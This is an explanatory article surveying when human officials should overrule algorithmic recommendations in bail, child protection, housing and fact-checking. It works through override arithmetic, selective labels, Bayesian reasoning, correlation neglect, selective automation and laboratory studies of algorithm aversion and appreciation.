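# When people should overrule algorithmic recommendations in high-stakes public decisions, and how often they do

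## What it means to overrule an algorithm, and how to tell whether it was right

In many public decisions about a person's liberty, health or safety, software now computes a recommendation from recorded facts, and an official, a doctor or a driver then follows or rejects it. Rejecting it is called overruling or overriding, which mean the same here. The software is often simple. Much of the evidence on overruling comes from criminal courts, where most tools are points systems. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, found only one tool for predicting crime in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A more typical example is the form that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which is reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). It gave a defendant points for facts such as lacking a settled local address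 (two points) or facing a new charge while another case was pending (seven). The total is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely someone is to do a particular thing, here to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

*AI in the court* (O'Brien and Kang, 2018) describes a hearing in Cleveland in August 2017, on the first day the city's judges had such scores. Two nights earlier, an officer had arrested 18-year-old Hercules Shepherd Jr. at a traffic stop with a small bag of cocaine. The front of his file showed two out of six for the likelihood of another crime and one out of six for the likelihood of skipping court, which made him a strong candidate for release on low bail. Shepherd had no criminal record, and college basketball coaches were interested in him. Two more missed days of class could get him expelled, and his public defender raised that risk. Judge Jimmy Jackson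 Jr. looked at the scores, heard the lawyer and released Shepherd on a personal bond.

Jackson's decision agreed with the scores, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) includes a redacted report from another American city in which the officer who prepared it disagreed with the algorithm. The defendant scored four out of six for new crime and five out of six for missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with regular visits to the pretrial office. The officer urged the judge to be harsher. The defendant was homeless and was accused of endangering children. The officer noted a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, signs of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges. Most of this is private information, meaning facts that the human decision-maker has and the algorithm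 does not. The earlier release is less clearly private, because the city's algorithm already uses pretrial release status, and a judge who adds weight for it may be counting it twice.

### Who has final authority

Final authority is the power to make the decision that takes effect when a person and an algorithm disagree. In Cleveland, the judge had full authority and the score was advice. The court's presiding judge, Ronald Adrine, told O'Brien and Kang that the score was one factor among several.

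A recommendation can also be a default from which the official may depart. Kentucky's judges had long received risk levels, but in June 2011 the state legislature added a recommendation of no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calls this a "presumptive default", though a weak one, since the median judge departed from it about two-thirds of the time. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, still found an effect when she compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. The method of calculating risk had not changed, and she estimates that the recommendation by itself raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near that line. Her explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation bear less of the blame if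 the defendant then commits a crime, which makes leniency less risky for them.

Her study also shows why a prediction differs from a recommendation. A score of 13 implies no action until someone sets a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the recommended action changes. An official who receives only a score can disagree with it but has no recommendation to overrule.

In other systems the machine acts and the person can stop it. A car's driver-assistance system brakes and steers without waiting for approval, and the driver can take over with the wheel or a pedal. If the driver does nothing, the machine's action stands, whereas a judge has to act before anyone is released.

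Finally, the machine or a fixed rule can act alone. Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a programme that automatically released people who had low risk scores and faced only certain minor charges. These cases bypassed judges, while everyone else went to a judge as before (Albright, 2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*). In a version still running, Kentucky Pretrial Services staff can release low- to moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, or with some lesser felonies, on set criteria and without contacting a judge. This is close to selective automation, in which the machine decides the cases it can predict with high confidence and people decide the rest. Some laws rule out full automation by requiring a human decision-maker, but a person can overrule the machine only if they have some power to depart from its output.

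### Over-reliance and under-reliance

With two possible actions, such as release and detention, a recommendation is either right or wrong and the official either follows or rejects it.

| | Official follows it | Official rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses the two error terms in this way and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Many experiments instead measure how often people switch to the machine's answer after first giving their own, or the "weight of advice", which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the machine's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build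 human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of how much people rely on a system, and whether they rely on it rightly as a harder question. A person who always agrees with a very accurate system will score well on both agreement and accuracy without examining any cases.

Researchers who record people's answers before showing them the advice can define the errors more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The table above would also count people who were wrong from the start and received equally wrong advice, but the paper excludes them because the advice changed nothing. Court records rarely permit the narrower definition. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, judges received the risk scores and the other facts in a single report, so nobody knows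 what they would have decided without the scores.

The table also requires a definition of "right". For bail, Angelova and colleagues use the outcome. Release is right if the defendant would attend court and stay out of trouble, and detention is right if not. A sensible decision can therefore turn out wrong through bad luck, so the measure shows very little about a judge until it covers many cases. It suits bail decisions in that city because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges who pass sentence may legitimately weigh punishment and deterrence as well, so a study that looks only at reoffending will count some of their considered decisions as errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem.

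### Why an override rate does not measure quality

Suppose an algorithm recommends one of two actions in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 850. Two officials, Ames and Boyd, each overrule it 150 times, so each has an override rate (the share of recommendations rejected) of 15 per cent. Ames rejects 100 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones, while Boyd rejects 15 wrong ones and 135 right ones. The last row of the table shows the average result for an official who picks 150 cases to overrule at random.

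| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrules | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Ames | 100 | 50 | 900 |
| Boyd | 15 | 135 | 730 |
| Lottery | 22.5 | 127.5 | 745 |

Ames improves on the algorithm by 50 decisions. Boyd does worse than the algorithm by 120 decisions, and also does worse than the lottery. An auditor who saw only their override rates could not tell which of them had improved on the algorithm.

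The general rule is short. Let *n* be the number of overrulings and *p* the share of them that are right. With two possible actions, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision, so *np* overrulings each add one. The other *n*(1 − *p*) each lose one. The change in the number of correct decisions is therefore

*np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1).

For Ames *p* is two-thirds and the change is +50. For Boyd *p* is one-tenth and the change is −120.

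Overruling helps only if more than half of the overrulings are right, which means a *p* above 0.5. The lottery has a *p* of 0.15, because 15 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. An official with a *p* of 0.4 is much better than chance at spotting the machine's mistakes, but 150 overrulings would still include 60 right and 90 wrong, a net loss of 30 correct decisions. So evidence that officials overrule "the right sort of case" more often than chance would predict is not enough to show that they should be overruling.

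An official who overrules an algorithm more than twice as often as it errs is bound to lower the number of correct decisions. Suppose the algorithm is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and the official overrules 150 of its recommendations. Even if those include all 50 wrong ones, the official also rejects 100 right ones and ends with 900 correct decisions. Below twice the error rate, the override rate alone doesn't show whether overruling helped. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, and judges who did worse, overruled it at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

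The formula must change when there are more than two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose, which leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged. The gain is then the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced.

### When the two errors have different costs

Counting correct decisions treats every error as equally bad. If a right overruling prevents harm *a* and a wrong one causes harm *b*, the net benefit of *n* overrulings is *n*[*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*], where *p* is the share that are right. Overruling therefore does more good than harm when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). When the two harms are equal, this threshold is one half, as before.

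*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that answers community health workers' questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. If the second error is four times as harmful as the first, she should reject any answer she thinks is more than 20 per cent likely to be wrong. Where ordinary care is poor, rejecting a correct answer does more harm, so the case for caution is weaker.

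In bail decisions, the direction of the overruling matters too. A court might consider releasing someone who then offends or disappears three times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. In that case, a judge who detains against a recommendation to release needs to be right only a quarter of the time, while one who releases against a recommendation to detain needs to be right three-quarters of the time. If the court instead considers needless detention three times as bad, the two requirements are reversed.

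No data set contains the correct weights, but the better studies can show the trade-off. Albright estimates that Kentucky's automatic releases spared defendants a total of 26 days in detention for each additional missed court appearance. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on values, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the same of the threshold in a risk tool. Choosing the weights also sets the threshold. If a wrongful release counts three times as much as a wrongful detention, and the score estimates risk accurately, the tool should recommend detention for anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent. Most defendants just above that line would have behaved well if released, so most recommendations to detain them are "wrong" by simple counting, but a court that accepts those weights may still want them.

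Angelova and colleagues distinguish two reasons a judge might overrule an algorithm. She may accept its ranking of defendants but want to release a larger or smaller share of them, or she may think it ranked this defendant wrongly. Only a disagreement about ranking tests whether she has useful information that the algorithm lacks.

### Selective labels

The arithmetic above works only if someone knows which recommendations were right, and in courts often nobody does. A court learns whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the human decision determines which outcomes ("labels") anyone gets to see.

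| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Outcome known? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Releases | Yes |
| Release | Detains (overrules) | No |
| Detain | Releases (overrules) | Yes |
| Detain | Detains | No |

So *p* can be observed for lenient overrulings but not for harsh ones, which made up about half of all overrulings in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The algorithm's accuracy is uncertain for the same reason, since the figure of 850 in the example assumes that all 1,000 outcomes are known. Missing outcomes can also affect how the algorithm is built. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns about the people whom earlier decision-makers selected, not about everyone whose cases they decided.

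In child protection, by contrast, a worker on a maltreatment hotline decides whether to screen a call in for investigation, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the outcome is visible only if she does. The agency can therefore learn whether she was right to override a recommendation to screen a call out, but not whether she was right to override a recommendation to screen one in. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that this problem is common wherever an earlier decision selects some people and excludes others.

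Using released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with the same score would have behaved can bias the results, because judges also detain people based on private information. If that information helps predict behavior, detained defendants are riskier than their scores suggest, and the estimate makes the judges' harsh overrulings look worse than they were. If the judges are reacting to noise, the bias may be small. Its size depends on how good the judges' private information is, which is what the study set out to measure.

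Angelova and colleagues found that, without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent. They got this range by supposing first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have offended or missed court. Seeing outcomes only for released defendants may also influence judges. McKay observes that a bail judge's mistakes come to light only when she has been lenient, which gives her a reason to detain that has nothing to do with the defendant. To narrow the range, researchers look for courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, where a lenient judge will release many defendants similar to those a stricter colleague detains.

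## Theory of when overruling improves a decision

### Meehl's broken leg

In a 1957 essay, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema from his age, academic subject and introversion. The equation gives Professor X a 90 per cent chance of going tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the equation and predict that he will stay at home.

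Meehl also explained that the equation left out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's several hundred cases, so he could not estimate their effect. The doctor's news is still safe to use, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get about. Meehl concluded that we should overrule a formula when the facts are as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

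His caution came from studies that compared clinical and statistical predictions of what people will do. An expert makes a clinical prediction by weighing the facts mentally, while a statistical prediction combines them with a formula or table. The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl, who reviewed the subject in 1996, concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored about 3,000 Illinois prisoners by counting favourable and unfavourable factors from an unweighted list of 21. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954, when Meehl published a book on the question, there were about 20 comparisons, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one.

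A later and larger review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989), counted nearly 100 comparisons and found the same result in almost all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and four colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis. Formulas were still more accurate when the experts were experienced. Experts also did relatively worse when they had interviews, although one would expect interviews to give them private information.

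Most of these studies compared experts with a formula but did not test what happens when the experts can overrule it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one that did. Clinicians used test results to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disorder. A formula got 83 per cent of new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58 per cent right without the formula and 75 per cent after seeing its answers. The advice helped them, but they would have done better by following it every time.

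The three reviewers concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Almost every file contains an odd detail that the formula ignores, and an expert can usually think of a reason why it matters. Experts may also never learn of their mistakes, such as when a judge detains a defendant needlessly.

Because real broken legs are rare, an official who imagines them even occasionally can spoil more decisions than she corrects. Suppose five cases in 1,000 contain a real one, and she spots all five. She also mistakes a harmless detail for a broken leg in 5 per cent of the other cases, which adds about 50 overrulings. If the algorithm is right in 85 per cent of those 50, she spoils about 42 correct recommendations and corrects seven or eight wrong ones by luck. Including the five real broken legs, she corrects about 12 decisions and spoils 42, a net loss of about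 30. She would break even if she imagined a broken leg in about one case in 140.

### Three grounds for overruling

A "broken leg", meaning a relevant fact that the official knows and the algorithm doesn't, justifies overruling because it changes the estimate of what will happen. An official who accepts the estimate may still have a reason to reject the recommendation, either because she would set a different threshold or because she has an aim that the algorithm leaves out.

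A small calculation shows how the three differ. Suppose a court assigns a benefit of 3 to detaining someone who would otherwise offend and a harm of 2 to detaining someone who would not. For a defendant with risk *r*, detention is worthwhile when 3*r* is greater than 2(1 − *r*), that is, when the risk is above 40 per cent. Private information changes the estimate of *r*. For example, a judge who learns of a threat to a witness may put the risk at 50 per cent when the tool put it at 20 per cent.

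A judge who uses a different threshold is weighing the two errors differently. If she thinks needless detention is as bad as a preventable crime, she will count both as 3 and detain only above 50 per cent. She has no extra information about the defendants between 40 and 50 per cent, and her objection applies to all of them equally, so she is disagreeing with the court's policy. If she is right, the court should move the threshold for everyone, because otherwise a defendant's liberty depends on which judge hears the case.

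An aim that the algorithm leaves out adds a term to the calculation. Suppose detention would leave a defendant's children without a carer, and the judge counts that as a further harm of 1 whether or not the defendant would offend. Detention is then worthwhile only when 3*r* is greater than 2(1 − *r*) + 1, which means a risk above 60 per cent. She may reasonably release a parent whose risk is 50 per cent. But half of the parents she released at that risk would go on to offend, and in a study that measured only offending, those releases would count as mistakes. This "omitted payoff" problem is familiar from sentencing.

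Homeless services are another example. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, point out that official rules often give housing to the most vulnerable household, while agencies judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed, which favours those who would benefit most. In their model, households compete for one place, and need is unrelated to benefit. The rule then picks the household that would benefit most only half the time when there are two households, and one time in ten when there are ten. It would do so more often if the neediest households also tended to benefit most.

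Pokharel and colleagues treat an override in favour of the greater benefit as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on who is entitled to choose the aim. If a legislature decided that housing should go to those in greatest need, a caseworker who gives it to someone else has replaced the legislature's aim with her own, even if the results are good. It is also hard to check afterwards whether officials were pursuing an omitted aim, because almost any pattern of overruling fits some aim. To test this, an agency needs its officials to state their aims before it looks at the outcomes.

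### How strong a private fact has to be

Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of offending at 20 per cent, and detention is warranted at 40 per cent. The judge knows something that the tool does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the strength that the fact must have. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

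new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how common the fact is among people who would offend, divided by how common it is among people who would not. A risk of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25, and a risk of 40 per cent is odds of 0.667, which is 2.67 times as high. The private fact therefore justifies detention only if it is at least 2.67 times as common among people who would offend as among those who would not.

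Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 defendants with a score of 20 per cent, 200 would offend and 800 would not. Suppose the fact is true of 24 per cent of those who would offend (48 people) and 9 per cent of those who would not (72 people). Then 48 of the 120 people with that fact would offend, which is exactly 40 per cent. Suppose instead that a weaker fact is true of 30 per cent of those who would offend (60 people) and 20 per cent of those who would not (160 people). The risk for people with that fact is then about 27 per cent. A judge would be right to think the weaker fact raises the risk, but she should still release the defendant.

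The further the score is from the threshold, the stronger the fact must be.

| Score | Recommendation at a 40% threshold | Private fact needed to justify overruling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 12.7 times as common among people who would offend |
| 10% | Release | 6 times as common among people who would offend |
| 20% | Release | 2.7 times as common among people who would offend |
| 30% | Release | 1.6 times as common among people who would offend |
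| 60% | Detain | 2.25 times as common among people who would not offend |
| 80% | Detain | 6 times as common among people who would not offend |

A broken leg is unusually strong evidence. To lower Professor X's chance of going to the cinema from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, a fact has to be almost 900 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go.

Officials rarely know these ratios. A judge may remember several defendants who were hostile in court and later offended, but not know how many hostile defendants caused no trouble. She also has to count the private facts that suggest lower risk, such as a new job or a relative who will drive the defendant to court, because if she looks only for reasons to worry, she will find some in most files.

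The likelihood ratio must also be calculated among people with the same score, so a fact already counted in the score adds nothing. Suppose that being on pretrial release for another charge is three times as common among people who offend as among people who don't, and that the tool gives it the correct weight. The rest of the defendant's record implies a risk of about 8 per cent, and the pretrial release raises the score to 20 per cent. A judge who notices the pretrial release and multiplies the odds by three again gets 43 per cent, which is above the threshold, so she detains someone whose risk is 20 per cent. The officer's report on the homeless defendant, described earlier, may have led to this mistake.

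A judge's information can also partly overlap with the score. Kentucky's form gave points for lacking a settled local address, so a judge there who learned that a defendant was homeless gained only a little information beyond what was already in the score.

The calculation assumes that 20 per cent of people with this score would offend. Selective labels make that hard to confirm, and a tool can become out of date. A points system may also give a fact too little or too much weight. The judge should then correct for the error, but without data on that tool she cannot tell whether to add weight or subtract it.

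### Correlation neglect

A judge can also double-count evidence by treating the algorithm's opinion as independent of her own when both rest on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several settings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much independence matters with a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of sick people and 1 per cent of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5 per cent, while two independent flags raise it to 83 per cent. But if the AI system read the same scan in the same way as the doctor, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 per cent.

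Their model considers a person who has to estimate a quantity, such as how ill a patient is. The person and the AI each see some of many small clues and average the ones they see. The precision of each average (the inverse of its variance), written τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI, rises with the number of clues in it. τ₀ represents what everybody knew beforehand, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

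A perfect reasoner would discount the shared clues, and advice could never make her estimates worse on average. The person in the model knows how accurate the AI is but treats its estimate as entirely new evidence. Writing *T* for τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared errors are:

- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. The table applies the formulas to a case where the person already knows 67 per cent of the AI's clues and τ₀ and τ_H are both 1.

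| Strength of the AI | Error, person alone | Error, person with AI | Error, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.511 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | **0.488** | 0.526 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | **0.435** |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because she double-counts evidence she had already used. An AI nearly as good as she is adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting, and the two together do better than either alone. A still stronger AI improves her estimates further, but her changes to its answers now do more harm than good, so the best arrangement is to let the AI decide.

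Whether the AI helps depends on the overlap, the share of its evidence that the person already knows. If the overlap is less than half, even a very weak AI helps. If it is more than half, the AI helps only once its strength reaches (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). When the overlap is very high (above three-quarters in this example), a joint decision is never best, and the stronger of the two should decide alone.

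Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI should eventually decide alone if it improves and people go on using it in the same way. This result depends entirely on people failing to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Someone who allowed for it would always add something, so training, or a display that separates new evidence from shared evidence, could postpone the point at which the AI should decide alone. The AI also needs enough usable records to reach that point, and it may never have them in a child protection case where the decisive facts are how a caller sounded and what a neighbour saw.

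The model leaves out much of what happens in public agencies. The person in it makes one kind of error and never ignores good advice, whereas real officials make that error and also ignore good advice. She estimates a quantity and is penalized by the size of her error, while a judge makes a yes-or-no choice, which even a large error may not change. Nobody seems to have measured λ for a court. It is probably high in bail decisions, because the judge and the tool both rely on the criminal record. In the model, joint decisions are least likely to help when λ is high.

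### Which cases should reach a person

If people improve the machine's answers in some cases and worsen them in others, an agency could send them only the cases in which they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to find those cases without first working out how people think. It requires a calibrated machine, meaning that of the statements it rates 80 per cent likely to be true, 80 per cent are true. If people who see that rating are right less than 80 per cent of the time, they are overruling the machine in the wrong places, and it should decide those cases itself. Measuring people's accuracy at every rating gives a curve, *V*(*x*), the share of human decisions that are correct when the machine's rating is *x*. An agency should automate wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than the machine's own accuracy, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

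They tested the method on fact-checking. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a rating from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw GPT-4o's rating of every one. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for GPT-4o alone. But when the rating was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o could do no better than chance. When the rating was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

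The results of the first stage therefore implied that the machine should decide the cases where its confidence was high and people should decide the rest. In September 2024, the researchers tested this arrangement and four others on new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No rating | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The exact rating | 72.3% |
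| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | No rating | 74.7% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact rating | 74.9% |

Selective automation beat showing people every rating by 2.6 percentage points, and it beat full automation by 1.6. Showing people the rating on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Ratings on those cases were near 50 per cent, so they gave people little information. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine, rather than from having both consider the same case.

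People overruled confident ratings mainly because they trusted their own research too much. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the machine would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the machine rated it certainly true than when the rating was inconclusive, though this seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

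GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, got 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements right by itself when it had web access. Using the curve from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would still send 13.9 per cent of statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people saw Sol's rating and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. These are predictions, because no new participants worked with Sol. Some of Sol's apparent errors were also mistakes in the answer key.

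The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which mix of cases reaches them. The second stage supported this assumption fairly well, as predictions for the new arrangements were off by at most 1.6 points. It helped that people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's. Amin and colleagues object that the assumption usually fails when the person and the machine share evidence, as judges and risk tools do.

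Public decisions raise other difficulties. Fact-checkers' decisions can be scored against known answers, but a court can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem), so it can't draw the accuracy curve for them. The experiment also counted both kinds of error equally. An agency can weight them differently, but it has to agree on the weights first. Some people also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a person should decide on someone's liberty even when a machine would be more accurate, and an accuracy curve can't settle that argument.

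Selective automation can also miss exceptions like the one in Meehl's example. The equation gave a 90 per cent probability that Professor X would go to the cinema, so his case would have been decided without human review, despite his broken leg. A machine's confidence depends on the recorded facts, and it can stay high even when an unrecorded fact makes them irrelevant. An agency that automates confident cases therefore needs another way to find such facts, such as giving the defendant or a caseworker the right to request a review. Kentucky reduces the danger differently, by limiting automatic release to low-risk people with less serious charges.

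### Where to spend human effort within a case

A person may be needed for only part of a case, so sending whole cases to either a person or a machine may waste effort. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in scientific peer review. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and had a language model score all ten. A rule then chose a few aspects for a human reviewer to score, and a statistical model used all the scores to predict the paper's final score. On about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, this method was nearly as accurate as full human review, with 20 to 30 per cent of the human input.

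In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much that aspect affects the final decision and how uncertain it remains after the AI has scored it. By the same reasoning, a child protection agency could have its workers spend their time on important questions that the records answer badly, such as whether a relative can take the child in, and leave counting earlier referrals to a computer.

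Tan and colleagues treat the human score as the truth, so every human correction counts as right. Their results show how efficiently a system can reproduce what reviewers would have decided, but not whether reviewers correct the machine in the right places. An agency that applied the method to its own past decisions would also reproduce the errors in those decisions.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, suggest having the algorithm pick out a few facts from a long file instead of making a recommendation, and leaving the decision to the official. She can combine these facts with what she knows privately, and seeing them may make it easier to avoid counting them twice. In a simulation with survey data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the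 same ones, and also did better than showing all 43 available facts.

Officials may differ in how they interpret a tool's selection of facts. If the tool highlights a past conviction only when it is unusually serious, an experienced official will learn that no highlight means no unusually serious conviction, while a new one will assume that the defendant has an average record. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection rule designed for the experienced reader can do arbitrarily badly with the new one, and they recommend designing for the reader who takes the facts at face value. Their simulated readers reason correctly about the facts they see and share the designer's aims. A vendor or agency with other aims could mislead an official by choosing which true facts to show.

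### A budget of overrides

Another way to limit false broken legs is to ration overrides. Agencies often do this informally, because places in housing or hospitals are scarce and supervisors question departures from the rules. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. In each case she sees how much good an override would do and decides whether to use one. She does best by overriding only when the gain is at least the expected value of saving that override for later, which is lower when she has more overrides left.

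Suppose an official can overrule the algorithm in only one of the next two cases. In one agency, overruling gains 10 in half of all cases and nothing in the rest. In another, it gains 2 in 45 per cent of cases, 82 in 5 per cent, and nothing in the rest. The average gain is 5 in both agencies, so she should overrule in the first case only if the gain is more than 5. That happens half of the time in the first agency but only 5 per cent of the time in the second.

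The best rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same number leaves this rate unchanged, because the value of saving an override for later rises by the same factor. A good caseworker will wait if a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, but she will override early and routinely if the gains are all of similar size. Two agencies can therefore have very different override rates even when both use their discretion well.

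They compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. The caseworkers had no algorithm at the time, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When more transitional housing places had come free in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to move households down to an emergency shelter against the rule, with the odds falling by 19 per cent for a typical increase in free places. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, which fits a model of early, routine spending. But cases that build up over the weekend could produce the same pattern, and any theory in which scarcity affects discretion would predict the response to free places, so the results are consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it.

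The model's main weakness here is that it assumes the caseworker sees the true gain from each override, so every override she makes is an improvement, whereas real officials have to guess. A budget could still help them by making them drop their weakest objections, but only if they can tell which those are. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suspected that clinicians might gain an advantage over formulas by overruling them less often. A fixed budget is also hard to reconcile with a duty to treat like cases alike, because a family whose case comes up after the overrides have run out will be refused what an identical family received a week before.

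## Laboratory experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Overruling an algorithm helps only when people pick the right cases, and this is easiest to check in a laboratory. Researchers choose tasks with known answers, which removes the selective labels problem, and randomly assign who gets advice. Most participants are students or people recruited online, and they usually earn a small bonus for accuracy.

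### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies of when people abandon a statistical model. In the first, 361 volunteers played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A model made the same predictions from the same application data. Some volunteers first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

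The model forecast much better than people did. In the business school task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet volunteers who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened when volunteers could choose between the model and another participant's forecasts, and when they ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been chance in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

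People forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed to the model's loss of support. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people got two, so high expectations can't fully explain why only the model lost support.

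Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier guesses. People moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 per cent when they thought people had. Experiments on predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction gave similar results. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the romantic attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected algorithm aversion.

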